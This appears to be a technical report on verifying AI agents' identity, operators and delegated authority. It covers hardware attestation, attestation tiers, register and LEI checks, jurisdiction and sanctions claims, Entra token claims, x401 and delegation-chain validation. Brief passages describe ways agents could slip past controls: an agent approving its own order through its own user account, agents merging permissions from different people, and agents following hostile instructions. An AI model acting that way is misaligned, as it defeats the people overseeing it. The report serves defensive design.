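Hardware attestation reduces the need to rely on the platform's own claim about what is running. As a program loads, the machine computes a hash of the program's code, called a measurement. A protected part of the processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The recipient checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value expected for that program. If somebody has changed the code, the two values differ.

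Different machines provide very different guarantees. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, a design from November, sorts them into four levels so that a service can set rules without knowing every vendor's format:

| Level | Where the agent's key is | What else the level covers |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | Nothing |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, or the agent has only a cloud identity | No hardware isolation |
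| AL2 | In a dedicated security chip | The rest of the machine's software is not isolated |
| AL3 | In a protected area of the processor | The same area isolates the agent's code, and the hardware measures the software that runs it |

A service could then require, for example, AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes a software package. A developer's laptop would typically reach AL2, which means a thief can't copy the key out of the chip, but malicious code on the laptop might still try to get the chip to sign something. Ganesan's design won't sign for programs it didn't launch, though this check is weaker on operating systems that can't reliably tell which program started another. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

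Even at AL3, the evidence covers only what the hardware measured. If the agent calls a model on another company's server, measuring the agent's program doesn't establish which model answered. And an unaltered program can still follow a hostile instruction.

Another option is to have an independent attester examine the agent, since someone with no stake in the sale has less reason to exaggerate. But attesters can be careless or paid by the platform, and their statements cover only what they examined. Among P3P sites with a TRUSTe privacy seal, 34% had faulty codes, about the same share as among P3P sites without the seal.

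The shop also has to decide which attesters to believe. Indicio proposes machine-readable trust lists, according to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*. Two agents that had never met could use such a list to check whether each other's issuers were recognised. McGuinness expects authorization servers to keep similar lists of well-known platforms' attesters. A list saves each shop from investigating every attester, but somebody still has to investigate attesters before adding them and remove any that prove unreliable.

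### Tests by the verifier and audits afterwards

The verifier can check some claims itself. Comparing a request's network address with a published list takes almost no time and would have exposed DataDome's fake agent. This check works less well for agents that run on the customer's own computer, because they use the customer's address.

A site can also watch how a visitor behaves. In Akamai's research, sessions with AI agents often had gaps of two to three seconds between mouse movements while the agent worked out what to do next. The method sometimes misclassified people as agents, typically when they opened a page, clicked one link and left. Timing can help a site detect an agent, but it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the customer has allowed the purchase.

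A test of the agent's work is more useful if the result is what matters, but an agent that passes once may not pass again. Otsuka and colleagues note that a model can respond differently to the same input even when its weights haven't changed.

Finally, somebody can check a claim after the event, provided that the agent and its operator can't rewrite the records undetected. In Ganesan's design, a separate program on the machine records each action that needs a credential, and each record includes a hash of the one before, so removing or editing a record breaks the chain. Each request also includes the latest hash, which gives the services that the agent calls evidence of the chain's state at that time. Someone with administrator rights can still switch the recording off, but this leaves a gap that an auditor can detect.

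An audit comes too late to prevent the first loss. It can discourage false claims only if an auditor is reasonably likely to find them and the party responsible is then penalized. Otherwise, it deters false claims no better than the FTC deterred the websites with false privacy codes.

### McGuinness's three assurance tiers

McGuinness's draft reduces some of these differences to three tiers. The tiers depend on the attester, the party that recognises each running agent and signs the claims about it.

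- In platform self-attestation, the attester is the platform's own control system. Its claims come from the platform's internal bookkeeping.
- In hardware-rooted attestation, the attester also uses evidence from a protected area of the processor. Claims about the environment in which the agent runs then rest on the hardware.
- In independent attestation, the attester is separate from the platform's operator. One example is a company that attests the agents it runs on somebody else's platform.

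Services may set different rules for each tier. They must not treat a platform's claim about its own model as independently verified, and nobody may present self-attestation as either of the other two tiers. Self-attestation is even weaker than usual for an agent on a user's computer, because the platform vouches that it opened the session for a logged-in account and linked that session to a key, but not that the computer is free of malicious software.

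The tiers don't form a simple ranking. Hardware can provide strong evidence about which code is running but none about which company is responsible for it. An independent attester might know the company well without having examined the code.

Independence also depends on the claim. If Dana's employer attests its own agents on a rented platform, those agents fall in the third tier because the employer is separate from the platform. But if the employer claims that an agent belongs to its purchasing department, it is still describing itself.

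McGuinness chooses not to define a standard claim that names the tier. He argues that the tier is a judgement the authorization server makes when it decides to trust an attester, and that a standard claim would give this judgement "the same apparent authority as the attested claims it summarizes". He also thinks it is too early to fix the meaning of the tiers, and that a later document could add a claim if people come to use the tiers consistently.

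The draft is right not to let platforms state their own tier, because dishonest ones would pick the best. But a shop that relies on someone else's authorization server may then not know which tier an agent is in. The draft lets the parties define their own claim to convey the tier, which works if they already have an agreement, but not for a stranger's agent.

### Recording the check behind each claim

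Recording the backing for each claim separately is more informative. The OpenID Foundation (2024) treats assurance as a property of a claim or group of claims, not of the whole login. For example, a service might have verified a person's email address, or it might be relying only on what the person said.

*OpenID Identity Assurance Schema Definition 1.0* (Lodderstedt, Fett and colleagues, 2024) puts checked claims in a container called `verified_claims`. One part holds the claims and the other describes how they were verified. Unverified claims stay outside the container so that a recipient can't accidentally confuse the two. The specification became final in October 2024, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — OpenID identity assurance 1.0* (2026) made it an international standard in May 2026.

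It was designed for claims about people, but its authors expect others to reuse the part about verification. An agent credential might adapt it like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "verified_claims": {
    "verification": {
      "trust_framework": "example_operator_rules",
      "time": "2026-11-30T09:12Z",
      "evidence": [{
        "type": "electronic_record",
        "check_details": [{
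          "check_method": "register_lookup",
          "organization": "Example Checks Ltd",
          "check_id": "c-20417",
          "time": "2026-11-30T09:10Z"
        }],
        "record": {
          "type": "company_register",
          "source": { "name": "Example Register" }
        }
      }]
    },
    "claims": { "operator_name": "Office Example Ltd" }
  }
}
```

Here `trust_framework` identifies the rules that the issuer followed. `organization` is the company that did the check, which the issuer should name if it didn't do the check itself. `check_method` and `time` record how and when the check was done. `check_id` is a reference number that the issuer must be able to trace to the details of the check during an audit.

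The register lookup in the example shows that Office Example Ltd exists, but not that it operates this agent. `evidence` is a list, so the issuer could add a second entry for a check that links the company to the agent's key. The shop can see if that entry is missing.

The only required field in `verification` is `trust_framework`, so an issuer can follow the standard and still reveal very little about its checks. However, recipients should ignore verified claims under a framework they don't recognise. By contrast, Internet Explorer ignored P3P codes it didn't recognise and let the cookie through.

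*Attribute Metadata*, a NIST report (Grassi, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2018), had earlier proposed similar labels for each piece of information about a person. These include where the value originated, who is providing it, who verified it, how, and when they last did so. Another label, pedigree, classifies the value as authoritative, sourced, derived or self-asserted.

An advantage of this scheme is that an issuer can say explicitly that it hasn't checked something. If the platform copied the employer's name from a sign-up form, it could label the name `Self-Asserted` and `Not Verified`. But the only listed options for who verified a value are its origin, its provider or nobody, so an outside checker would need a new option, whereas `verified_claims` already has a field for one.

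With either scheme, the description of the check is still a claim by the issuer, and a dishonest issuer could invent it. But others can look into the details. The shop can ask Example Checks Ltd about the lookup, and an auditor can ask to see the file behind `c-20417`. If somebody occasionally does ask, inventing these details is riskier than falsely adding the word "verified" to a token.

### The best available checks

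The last column of the table shows what a verifier still has to take on trust after the best check now available.

| Kind of claim | Best check now available | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Signature with a key that the developer publishes on its own domain | Whether the signed software or model is the one now running |
| Model | The platform's configuration records; hardware attestation if the model runs inside the measured environment | Which model answered, if the agent calls one on another company's server |
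| Operator | Lookup in a company register, plus proof that the company controls the agent's key or domain | Whether the company is honest, and whether it can really stop the agent |
| Principal | Login and approval at an authorization server that the verifier trusts; an identity check if the person's legal name matters | Whether somebody else used the account |
| Permitted actions | The grant itself, from an authorization server that recorded the principal's approval | Whether the principal understood the request |
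| Certifications | Confirmation from the body that did the test or audit | Whether the agent has changed since, and whether the result predicts its behaviour |
| Jurisdiction | The operator's place of incorporation, from an official register | Which law applies to a particular action |

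## Naming the responsible organisations and the law they answer to

The shop can look up Office Example Ltd in a company register only if the credential contains that name. The credential might instead contain the name of the platform or of the company that trained the model. An accurate register entry for either organisation doesn't help a shop that needs somebody to stop the agent.

### One field for four companies

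Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal requires an `agent_provider` claim, which is meant to establish who is accountable for the agent. The proposal defines the provider as the organisation responsible for "creating, training, deploying, and/or hosting" the agent's infrastructure, but its table of claims mentions only providing or hosting.

In Dana's case, four companies could fit the first definition. Suppose Larch trained the model, Quill wrote the program around it, Office Example deployed the agent, and the platform hosts it. An issuer could name any of them in the field and still comply. The value is a plain string, so the shop can't tell which role the named company plays.

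Any rule the shop bases on this field could therefore go wrong. If the shop blocked the provider `Larch` after a bad order, it would turn away unrelated customers whose agents run Larch's model. It would also miss the agent that placed the order if that agent returned on a platform that enters the host's name in the field instead.

The `agent_owner` claim in Sharif's draft, last revised in August 2026, comes closer to identifying the operator, since the owner is whoever deployed and controls the agent. But a consultancy might deploy an agent that its client then controls. The owner can also be either a user or an organisation, so the claim could refer to Dana or her employer. Its value may be only an account identifier, such as `user_2fK9xLm3nP7qR8s`. Sharif requires the verifier to confirm that the account is active, but this doesn't tell the shop whom to contact.

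Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a directory service for companies' agents, distinguishes the organisation that built an agent from the one that operates it. Each agent comes from a template, called a blueprint, which records the builder as the "verified publisher". The agent itself belongs to the customer's section of the directory. A software company can therefore offer one blueprint to many customers without appearing to operate all their agents.

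Agent credentials likewise need separate claims for the model developer, the software developer, the platform and the operator, though not every credential needs all four.

### Whom to block, whom to complain to and who pays

After a run of fraudulent orders, the shop could easily block the whole platform, because the platform signs the tokens. Suppose 10,000 agents on the platform each place one order, and 20 of these orders are unauthorised. On the earlier figures, where the shop earns $10 from a good order and loses $50 on an unauthorised one, refusing all the orders would avoid $1,000 in losses but give up $99,800 in earnings. If the 20 unauthorised orders all came from one operator with 30 agents, blocking only that operator would avoid the same losses and give up $100.

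The operator is usually the right party to block. Blocking the platform makes sense if it tolerates abuse, or if the shop can't tell the platform's customers apart. A software developer's name helps when the program has a known flaw that affects every operator. In Entra, for example, an administrator can disable a blueprint, and then no agent made from it can log in. The model developer's name is rarely useful for blocking, since honest and dishonest operators can use the same model.

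An opaque customer number would be enough to block an operator without knowing its legal name. The platform would have to use the same number for all of the operator's agents and not issue a new one when the operator opens another account.

A complaint has to reach somebody who can stop the agent and find out what happened, which again means the operator. For this purpose, a working contact address is more useful than a name. If the operator is a private person, the credential shouldn't disclose their name to every website. The platform could receive the complaint and pass it on, like the intermediary that Chan and colleagues suggest.

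Liability is harder, because it depends on the law and on what went wrong. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada was liable as the chatbot's operator, but in other cases a defect in the model or the program might make its developer liable. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product if it comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so a shop couldn't use it to recover the price of the paper.

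Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, likewise found that responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. A credential can help a lawyer find these parties, but its issuer can't decide which of them is responsible. Sharif's draft defines the owner as responsible for the agent's actions, but that is a legal conclusion that a court might not share.

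For most verifiers, the credential should identify the operator. The platform is often already listed as the issuer, and an investigator can usually get the developers' names from the platform's records later. It would help if the operator also signed a statement accepting its role, because a company named only in the platform's claim could deny any connection to the agent.

### An identifier for each running agent

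When a platform registers with an authorization server, it typically receives a single client identifier (`client_id`) and runs all its customers' agents under it. There may be thousands of these agents, with a new one for every session or task. As McGuinness points out in his July draft, a service that receives only the `client_id` can't set permissions for one agent, trace its actions or contain the damage if it misbehaves.

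His remedy is a required claim, `agent_instance_id`, whose value the attester assigns to each running agent. In Dana's token, the value `agent-58c1` might become `https://platform.example/instances/58c1-0412`. McGuinness recommends web addresses like this because they clearly show who assigned the identifier. The authorization server copies the identifier into the access token, as the actor if the agent is acting for somebody else and as the subject if it is acting for itself.

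The identifier must be unique among all agents the attester vouches for, even if they belong to different clients, so a shop can use it without also checking the `client_id`. It must stay the same for as long as the agent runs. The attester must not give it to another agent while it is active or while an auditor might still need it.

The identifier must also not be derived from the agent's key. Software changes keys routinely, for example when it moves to another machine. If the identifier were a hash of the key, each change would appear to create a new agent. The shop's block would stop working, and an investigator could not connect the agent's actions before and after the change. Under McGuinness's rules, an agent with a new key has to get new tokens but keeps its identifier. A service that wants to recognise the key can use the `cnf` claim, which is already present.

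Two further rules make it harder for an agent to avoid identification. Once a platform has registered for the scheme, the authorization server must refuse its agents' requests for new tokens if they don't include evidence of which instance sent them. Some requests are exempt, such as those from the platform's own control system. If an agent starts a second agent that gets its own token, the first agent's identifier stays in that token's record of actors.

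Privacy and blocking conflict, however. McGuinness advises platforms to end each instance with its task or session, because a long-lived identifier lets every service build a history of the agent. But if Dana's agent exists for only five minutes, blocking it after a bad order achieves nothing, because the next order will come from a new instance.

The instance identifier is therefore best for tracing an order, and the operator's identifier for preventing another. McGuinness's draft defines no claim for the operator. Its optional `agent_platform` claim identifies only the software that runs the agents, such as a product and its version, so a shop would have to ask the platform which customer was behind the instance.

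### Checking an organisation's name

The easiest check is whether the operator controls its domain. A certificate authority, which issues certificates for encrypted web connections, asks the applicant to put a random value on the website or in the domain's DNS records. Only someone who controls the domain can do this. Operators that publish an agent's key under Web Bot Auth pass a similar test.

A key on a domain is good evidence only if the shop already knows the domain. If Office Example has ordered from an `office.example` email address for years, a key on that domain connects the agent to an existing customer.

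A company register adds a legal name, a number, an address and usually the directors. How reliable these details are depends on the register. The UK's Companies House, for instance, didn't make identity checks compulsory for new directors until November 2025. Register numbers aren't comparable across countries, so a credential has to include the name of the register a number comes from.

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) solves the second problem. It is a 20-character code defined in the standard ISO 17442, and its last two characters are check digits that catch typing errors. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs a free public database that gives each organisation's official name, address and register number, and often its parent companies. Organisations have to renew their entry every year, and the database shows which entries have lapsed. Many small companies have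 no LEI, because the requirement to have one comes mainly from financial regulation.

Like a register number, an LEI is public and needs separate evidence to link it to an agent. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is designed to supply that evidence. A GLEIF-approved issuer checks the organisation and gives it a signed credential, which contains the LEI and is tied to keys the organisation controls. The organisation can then sign credentials for its representatives, such as a finance director. A verifier follows the signatures back to GLEIF.

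Office Example could use the same keys to sign a statement that it operates Dana's agent. This would give the shop evidence that the company exists and accepts responsibility for running the agent, but the shop still would not know whether the company is honest.

### How a correct company name misled people

Web browsers have already tried showing people a verified company name. From 2007, website owners could buy an extended validation (EV) certificate. The certificate authority checked that the company legally existed, controlled the domain, and had authorised the applicant to request the certificate. Browsers then displayed the company's name beside the web address, often in green.

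In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll described registering a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtaining an EV certificate for it. The well-known payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware. US states keep separate registers, so both companies could legally use the name. Carroll said this cost $177 and took less than an hour. Browsers displayed "Stripe, Inc" for his site, and Safari hid the web address. Earlier that year James Burton had registered a British company called Identity Verified, so browsers showed those words next to his site's address.

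Neither researcher had lied to the certificate authority. The authority had confirmed that a company of that name existed and owned the site, but visitors wanted to know whether it was the Stripe they had heard of.

Showing a company's name in the address bar did little for visitors to honest sites either. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google reported a large field experiment in Chrome in which removing the name left most measures of users' behaviour unchanged. Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar that autumn.

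Carroll's certificate contained enough information to tell the two companies apart. EV certificates include the place of incorporation and the register number, but browsers showed only the name and the country. Software can easily compare numbers, so an agent credential should identify the operator by its register and number, or by its LEI, and include the name only for display. The shop's rules should then use the number. An AI agent that verifies operators by name could make the same mistake as Safari's users.

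### Five meanings of "jurisdiction"

Suppose a credential for Dana's agent contains `"jurisdiction": "IE"`, for Ireland. The operator, Office Example, is an Irish company. Dana lives in Northern Ireland, the model runs in a data centre in Finland, and the shop is German and sells under German law. The claim is true of the operator, but the shop would be wrong to apply it to Dana, her data or the sale.

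| Meaning | Kind of statement | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the operator is incorporated | Fact | Company register or LEI record |
| Where the principal lives | Fact about a private person, which can change | Identity document or a credential based on one |
| Where the model runs or the data is stored | Fact, often with several answers | Records of the platform and its cloud provider |
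| Which law governs the transaction | Agreed term, or a legal conclusion if the parties agreed nothing | The contract, then the courts' rules on choice of law |
| Where a licence is valid | Fact about the licence; whether the activity needs one is a legal conclusion | The regulator's register |

The location of data doesn't by itself determine which laws apply to it. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, covers Office Example's processing of personal data because the company is established in the EU, even if the data centre is elsewhere. US law can require an American cloud company to hand over data that it stores in Finland. A claim about the data's location may matter to a customer who has promised to keep records in one country, but it isn't enough to establish which countries' authorities can demand them.

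The governing law may depend on why Dana is buying. If the contract between the two companies didn't choose a law, EU rules would normally apply the law of the seller's country to a sale of goods. If Dana were buying paper for herself from a shop that targets customers where she lives, she could keep her home country's consumer protections even if the contract chose German law. An issuer couldn't work out the governing law when it signs the credential, because it doesn't yet know what the agent will buy, from whom or why.

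A licence covers only certain activities and countries. A payment company with an Irish licence can serve customers in Germany once it has notified the regulators, but the licence has not covered the UK since Brexit. The claim "licensed in Ireland" is therefore misleading for a British bank, and it is too vague for a German one. A useful claim would give the regulator, the licence number and the permitted activity.

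A credential should not have a general `jurisdiction` claim. The register entry already shows where the operator is incorporated, and a verifier that needs another fact about jurisdiction can request it specifically. The governing law belongs with the terms of the transaction.

### Legal terms attached to the transaction

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) follows this last approach. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* presented it on 24 June 2026 as an open standard for recording the terms on which agents buy and sell. The association, which arbitrates commercial disputes, maintains it with the technology company Integra Ledger. The specification is still a draft.

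Under the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, the seller, not the agent, publishes the legal information in a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file's only required field is the address of the seller's terms, which must be in a separate file that anyone can download. The connection must be encrypted, so the site's certificate ties the small file to the seller's domain, though this has the same limits as any domain check.

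The remaining fields are optional and form higher levels of trust. At the second level the shop also publishes a hash of the terms. Dana's agent downloads the terms, checks that they match the hash, and records the hash with the payment. Both sides keep a copy. If the shop later produces different terms, either side can hash them and show that the result doesn't match the recorded hash. At the third level the buyer's key signs the hash, which is evidence that the buyer accepted those terms. The fourth level adds a method for settling disputes, a jurisdiction and contact details.

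The American Arbitration Association says that none of this makes an agreement enforceable. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, which covers US and EU law, there is no binding authority on whether an agent commits its principal to a site's displayed terms merely by buying from it. A signature is stronger evidence of consent, but a court might still have to decide whether the agent had the authority to sign.

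The Legal Context Protocol also uses the word "jurisdiction" in a way that can mislead. A sample file gives the value `New York, USA`. Under the appendix, parties who accept this field and the dispute method choose both the forum, where a dispute will be heard, and the governing law. These can differ, as when a contract provides for arbitration in New York under English law. The full terms can spell this out, but an agent that reads only the short field would get the governing law wrong. Separate fields for forum and governing law would be better, though the appendix acknowledges that consumer law can override what the parties agreed.

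The association would gain from any standard that sends more disputes to arbitration. A sample file in a March version of the Legal Context Protocol listed the association's arbitration rules, but the later sample has a neutral placeholder. The basic mechanism doesn't depend on the choice of arbitrator, though, and the sample's separate addresses for legal, technical and dispute contacts are worth copying. If operators published a similar file, a shop with a complaint about an agent would know where to send it.

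### A sanctions result that can go stale

Sanctions laws forbid dealings with listed people and companies, so a bank has to know whether the party behind an agent is on a list. Sharif proposes an optional claim, `agent_sanctions_status`, with three values. `CLEAR` means screening of the agent and its owner found no match, `HIT` means it found a potential match, and `NOT_SCREENED` means nobody checked. Regulated financial firms must refuse an agent's transactions if the value is `HIT`. If they require screening, they must also refuse when the value is `NOT_SCREENED` or the claim is missing.

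`CLEAR` refers to "applicable sanctions lists", but the claim doesn't identify them. A company could be on the American list but not the British one. US sanctions also cover companies in which listed parties own at least half, even if those companies are on neither list. `HIT` is imprecise too, since a potential match may only be somebody whose name is similar to a listed one.

The screening result can also be out of date in a new token. Sharif recommends repeating the screening at least every 24 hours for agents that make financial transactions, and limiting tokens to an hour in general and five minutes for financial transactions. Suppose an issuer screens Office Example at noon on Monday and signs a one-hour token at 11:59 on Tuesday. At 12:58 the token is less than an hour old, but the result in it is almost 25 hours old. If the company went on a list on Monday afternoon, the token would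 still contain the result `CLEAR`. A five-minute token would barely help, because the result was already almost 24 hours old when the issuer signed.

Sharif recommends putting the time of the last screening in a `screened_at` claim or making it available separately. But the claim is optional, and the sample token lacks it. Without that time, a bank can't apply the 24-hour limit that Sharif recommends for regulated payment services. A daily check isn't always enough either, because EU rules on instant payments require banks to screen their customers immediately after new sanctions take effect, as well as at least once a day.

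A better claim would identify the company screened, the lists used and their dates, who did the screening and when. A bank with its own legal duty to screen would still find the operator's LEI or register number more useful, because it can check that against the current lists itself. The status claim is more useful to a small business that has no screening system but has reason to trust the issuer.

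### Government schemes and bank rules

China has gone furthest towards a national register of agents. On 26 June 2026 its standards authority announced GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven documents on connecting agents, including one on identity codes and one on identity management. *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, describes how registration would work. A registration provider verifies the agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a code and issues its credentials, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Each code belongs to a single agent, and two agents must authenticate each other before they interact.

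*China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 codes at a conference in Beijing in July. The standards are only guidance so far, but SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that the authority plans to make the identity code standard compulsory after pilot tests. Foreign companies' agents might then need a Chinese code as well as the identifier they use elsewhere.

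A register like this could give complainants one place to go and make blocking more effective, because revoking an agent's registration could affect every service that checks it. Both benefits depend on what the registration provider verifies, and the ministry doesn't say in its explanation whether that includes the operator's legal identity. It's also unclear whether a "single agent" is a product, one customer's deployment or a running instance. The small number of codes suggests that it isn't an instance, so services would still need something like McGuinness's identifier. China's five-year plan to 2030 also calls for standards on agent identifiers, but according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, it doesn't yet prescribe how agents will prove their identity or their authority to act for somebody.

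Estonia also plans to assign digital identities to AI agents, as Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* mentions in passing. The same questions apply, above all whether each identity will be traceable to a person or company accountable for the agent.

On 8 September 2026, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the staff of four banking agencies issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*. It deals with people who open bank accounts, and defines a verifiable digital credential as signed information about an individual, tied to a device and unlocked with something like a PIN or a fingerprint. A credential that describes an agent or a company doesn't fit this definition. The text is narrower than two accounts of it suggest. Biometric Update described it as permitting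 banks to accept verifiable credentials in customer checks, and an executive at Indicio cited it as a help in deciding whom to trust to vouch for a buyer.

Banks may, but don't have to, accept a government-issued credential, such as a mobile driving licence, if it shows nationality or residence and has a photograph or similar safeguard. The answers don't change existing law. Such a credential could help a bank establish who Dana is when she opens an account, but not whether an agent is hers or which company runs it.

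The answer on privately issued credentials is more relevant to agents. A bank may use such a credential as part of its checks, but remains responsible for ensuring that the issuer authenticates people as thoroughly as the bank would. To apply the same standard to a platform's claim about an agent's operator, a bank would first have to find out how the platform checks its customers.

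## Stating whom the agent acts for and what it may do

A bank may be satisfied that Office Example operates an agent and still have to refuse the agent's payment instruction, because not everyone at the company may spend its money. The bank also needs to know on whose authority the agent acts and what that person has allowed it to do.

### Impersonation and delegation

Under delegation, the token identifies both Dana and her agent, as the earlier token did with its `act` claim, whereas under impersonation it identifies only Dana. Delegation therefore lets the shop set a lower spending limit for agents than for people, and block a faulty agent without locking Dana out of her account. Impersonation allows neither, but it is convenient because it works even at services whose software has no support for agents.

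The benefits depend on the service using both identifiers. Kasselman and colleagues require services to consider both the user and the agent when deciding on access.

### Three token patterns in Microsoft Entra

In Entra, an agent can act for a user, act on its own, or use a user account that belongs to the agent. The user account is for agents that need to work as a human user does. An agent can't use its Entra identity outside its own organisation's section of the directory, so Office Example's internal purchasing system might receive an Entra token, but the outside shop wouldn't.

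Microsoft documents the claims that tell the patterns apart:

| Claim | Agent acting for Dana | Agent acting on its own | Agent with its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| `idtyp`, the type of subject | `user` | `app` | `user` |
| `oid`, the subject's identifier | Dana | The agent | The agent's user account |
| `azp` or `appid`, the actor | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Claim that holds the permissions | `scp` | `roles` | `scp` |
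| `xms_act_fct`, facts about the actor | Includes 11 | Includes 11 | Includes 11 |
| `xms_sub_fct`, facts about the subject | No agent value | Includes 11 | Includes 13 |

The number 11 stands for an agent and 13 for an agent's user account. The purchasing system needs these numbers because `idtyp` has the same value for Dana and an agent's user account. If large orders need a person's approval and the system accepts approval from any subject of type `user`, an agent with its own account could approve its own order. To prevent this, the system should reject approvals if either of the last two claims contains an agent value.

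Each of those claims can contain several numbers in any order. In Microsoft's sample token, the actor facts are `3 9 11` and the subject facts are `9 3 11`. A program that checks whether the whole value equals `11` would miss the agent, so it has to split the value at the spaces first.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about who the actor is. The list of claims identifies the agent as the actor, but the general explanation of tokens describes the blueprint, the agent's template, as the actor when an agent works for a user. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, writing for the security company Semperis, ran all three patterns and decoded the tokens. Each final token had the agent's own identifier in `appid`. The blueprint's identifier was in an intermediate token, which the software exchanges for the final one. A service can therefore use `azp` or `appid` to recognise an individual agent.

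Another claim, `xms_par_app_azp`, identifies the agent's parent application. Microsoft recommends that services log it but not base access decisions on it, because granting access by parent would admit many agents at once. If Office Example has made 40 agents from one blueprint and only one of them handles purchasing, a rule that admits the parent would let all 40 place orders. It would also admit any agent made from the blueprint later. Blocking by parent is less risky, since at worst it stops some harmless agents from working.

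This advice doesn't prevent every kind of broad access. In Vasilevitzky and Elkabas's test, the agent acting for a user could read the organisation's groups because it had inherited that permission from its blueprint. An administrator who makes a permission inheritable is in effect granting it based on the agent's parent blueprint, even if the service checks each agent separately.

### Proving an attribute without giving a name

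Dana's identifier in Entra means little outside her company, and an outside shop may not need to identify her anyway. If her agent adds wine for the office party to the order, the shop needs to know only that the buyer is old enough. The x401 protocol lets it ask for that one fact:

1. The agent requests the order, and the shop replies with a header called `PROOF-REQUEST`. This contains the claims the shop wants, usually the issuers it accepts, and a fresh random value.
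2. The agent passes the request unchanged to Dana's digital wallet, the app or service that holds her credentials.
3. Dana authorises the wallet to respond. The wallet produces a proof that includes the random value and, if the shop signed its request, is valid only for that shop.
4. The agent sends the order again with the proof attached. The shop checks the issuer, the random value and the claims.

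The agent doesn't need to be able to read the proof it carries. In Buchner and Agarwal's sample request, a bank asks only whether a customer credential has one of two assurance levels, and doesn't ask for a name. Proof, the company behind x401, offers a credential that can show a person's nationality, that they are over a required age, or that they may represent an organisation. According to Help Net Security, the credential can do this without revealing the person's full identity record.

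This works only if the credential's format lets the holder reveal some claims and withhold others. Buchner and Agarwal recommend such formats but don't require them. With an all-or-nothing credential, the shop would receive Dana's name along with her age. Even without a name, services may be able to link her visits if she reuses the same credential. A person proving signing authority must reveal which organisation they can sign for, because the shop needs to know that, but not necessarily which employee they are.

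The shop can leave its request unsigned, which makes x401 easier to use from unfamiliar software but also easier to abuse. A hostile website could obtain the shop's request, show it to a different person, and pass that person's proof of age back as its own. If the request is signed, the wallet can check that it comes from a website the shop has approved. A remote wallet can't make this check when the agent sends it the request, because there is no website to compare with the approved ones.

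x401 is weaker on what the agent may do. In Proof's *Introducing x401*, the company promises proof that leads back to a real person "who has explicitly provided scoped access to their identity". But the current draft defines no format for that scoped access and doesn't require the proof to be tied to a particular agent. Buchner and Agarwal list full delegation to an agent as an open question. For now, x401 suits an order where Dana can respond on her phone, but not one that her agent places while she is asleep.

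### Checking a delegation chain

Dana's agent might pass part of its work to a second agent, for example one that compares prices. The shop then needs to trace the second agent's authority back to Dana. In Nagabhushanaradhya's proposal from September 2025, the `delegation_chain` claim records each step with five required fields. A chain for this case might look like this:

| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 |
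|---|---|---|
| `iss`, who issued or validated the step | `auth.platform.example` | `auth.platform.example` |
| `sub`, who passes on authority | `dana@office.example` | `agent-58c1` |
| `aud`, who receives it | `agent-58c1` | `agent-90d4` |
| `delegated_at` | 12:00 | 12:01 |
| `scope` | `catalogue.read orders.create` | `catalogue.read` |

(In a real token the times would be numbers of seconds since 1970. `aud` means the receiving agent here, whereas in the token as a whole it means the service.)

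The shop checks the chain in this way:

- **Order in time.** Step 2 happened a minute after step 1, so nobody passed on authority before receiving it.
- **Trusted issuers.** The shop already accepts tokens from `auth.platform.example`, which issued both steps.
- **Matching parties.** The recipient in step 1 is `agent-58c1`, and so is the party passing on authority in step 2.
- **Shrinking scope.** Step 2 grants only `catalogue.read`, which is among the permissions in step 1.

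The chain passes. The second agent can read the catalogue, but the shop would refuse an order from it because the first agent did not pass on `orders.create`. The proposal also requires the shop to enforce any constraints in the steps, check any signatures on individual steps, and apply its own policy, such as a maximum chain length.

Suppose the scope in step 2 is `catalogue.read invoices.read`. The times, issuers and parties are still valid, but Dana never granted `invoices.read`, so the chain fails. The shop should refuse the second agent's request even if it is only to read the catalogue, since a chain with an invalid step is poor evidence for the rest of the agent's authority.

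This can happen without an attacker. The first agent may also work for the accounts department, which has allowed it to read invoices. It then has the permission, but not from Dana. Nagabhushanaradhya requires each scope to be a subset of the scopes the delegator holds, which could be read as allowing this chain. The safer reading is to compare the scopes at each step with those at the step before. Otherwise, an agent that works for several people could combine their permissions and pass on a mixture that none of them approved.

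The comparison must also account for what the scopes mean. If Dana had granted `orders`, which covers everything to do with orders, and her agent passed on `orders.create`, a simple string comparison would reject the narrower permission because it has a different name. The chain doesn't show that Dana herself had the permissions in step 1, so the shop has to look that up or rely on the issuer.

The seven rules also don't include a check that the last recipient is the agent presenting the token. The shop should add one, or it might accept a valid chain that leads to a different agent.

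Individual signatures are optional, so a chain may be only the platform's account of who authorised whom. Ganesan's design provides stronger evidence. Dana would sign the original grant, called a mandate, with her passkey, a login key stored on her phone or computer. An agent could pass on a narrower mandate only if Dana's mandate allowed it. The new mandate could not add services or actions, expire later, or accept weaker hardware protection for the agent's key.

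### Formats for permissions

Dana wants the agent to order up to ten boxes of paper from one shop for at most $400. Formats differ in how much of this they can express:

| Format | What it could contain | Main weakness |
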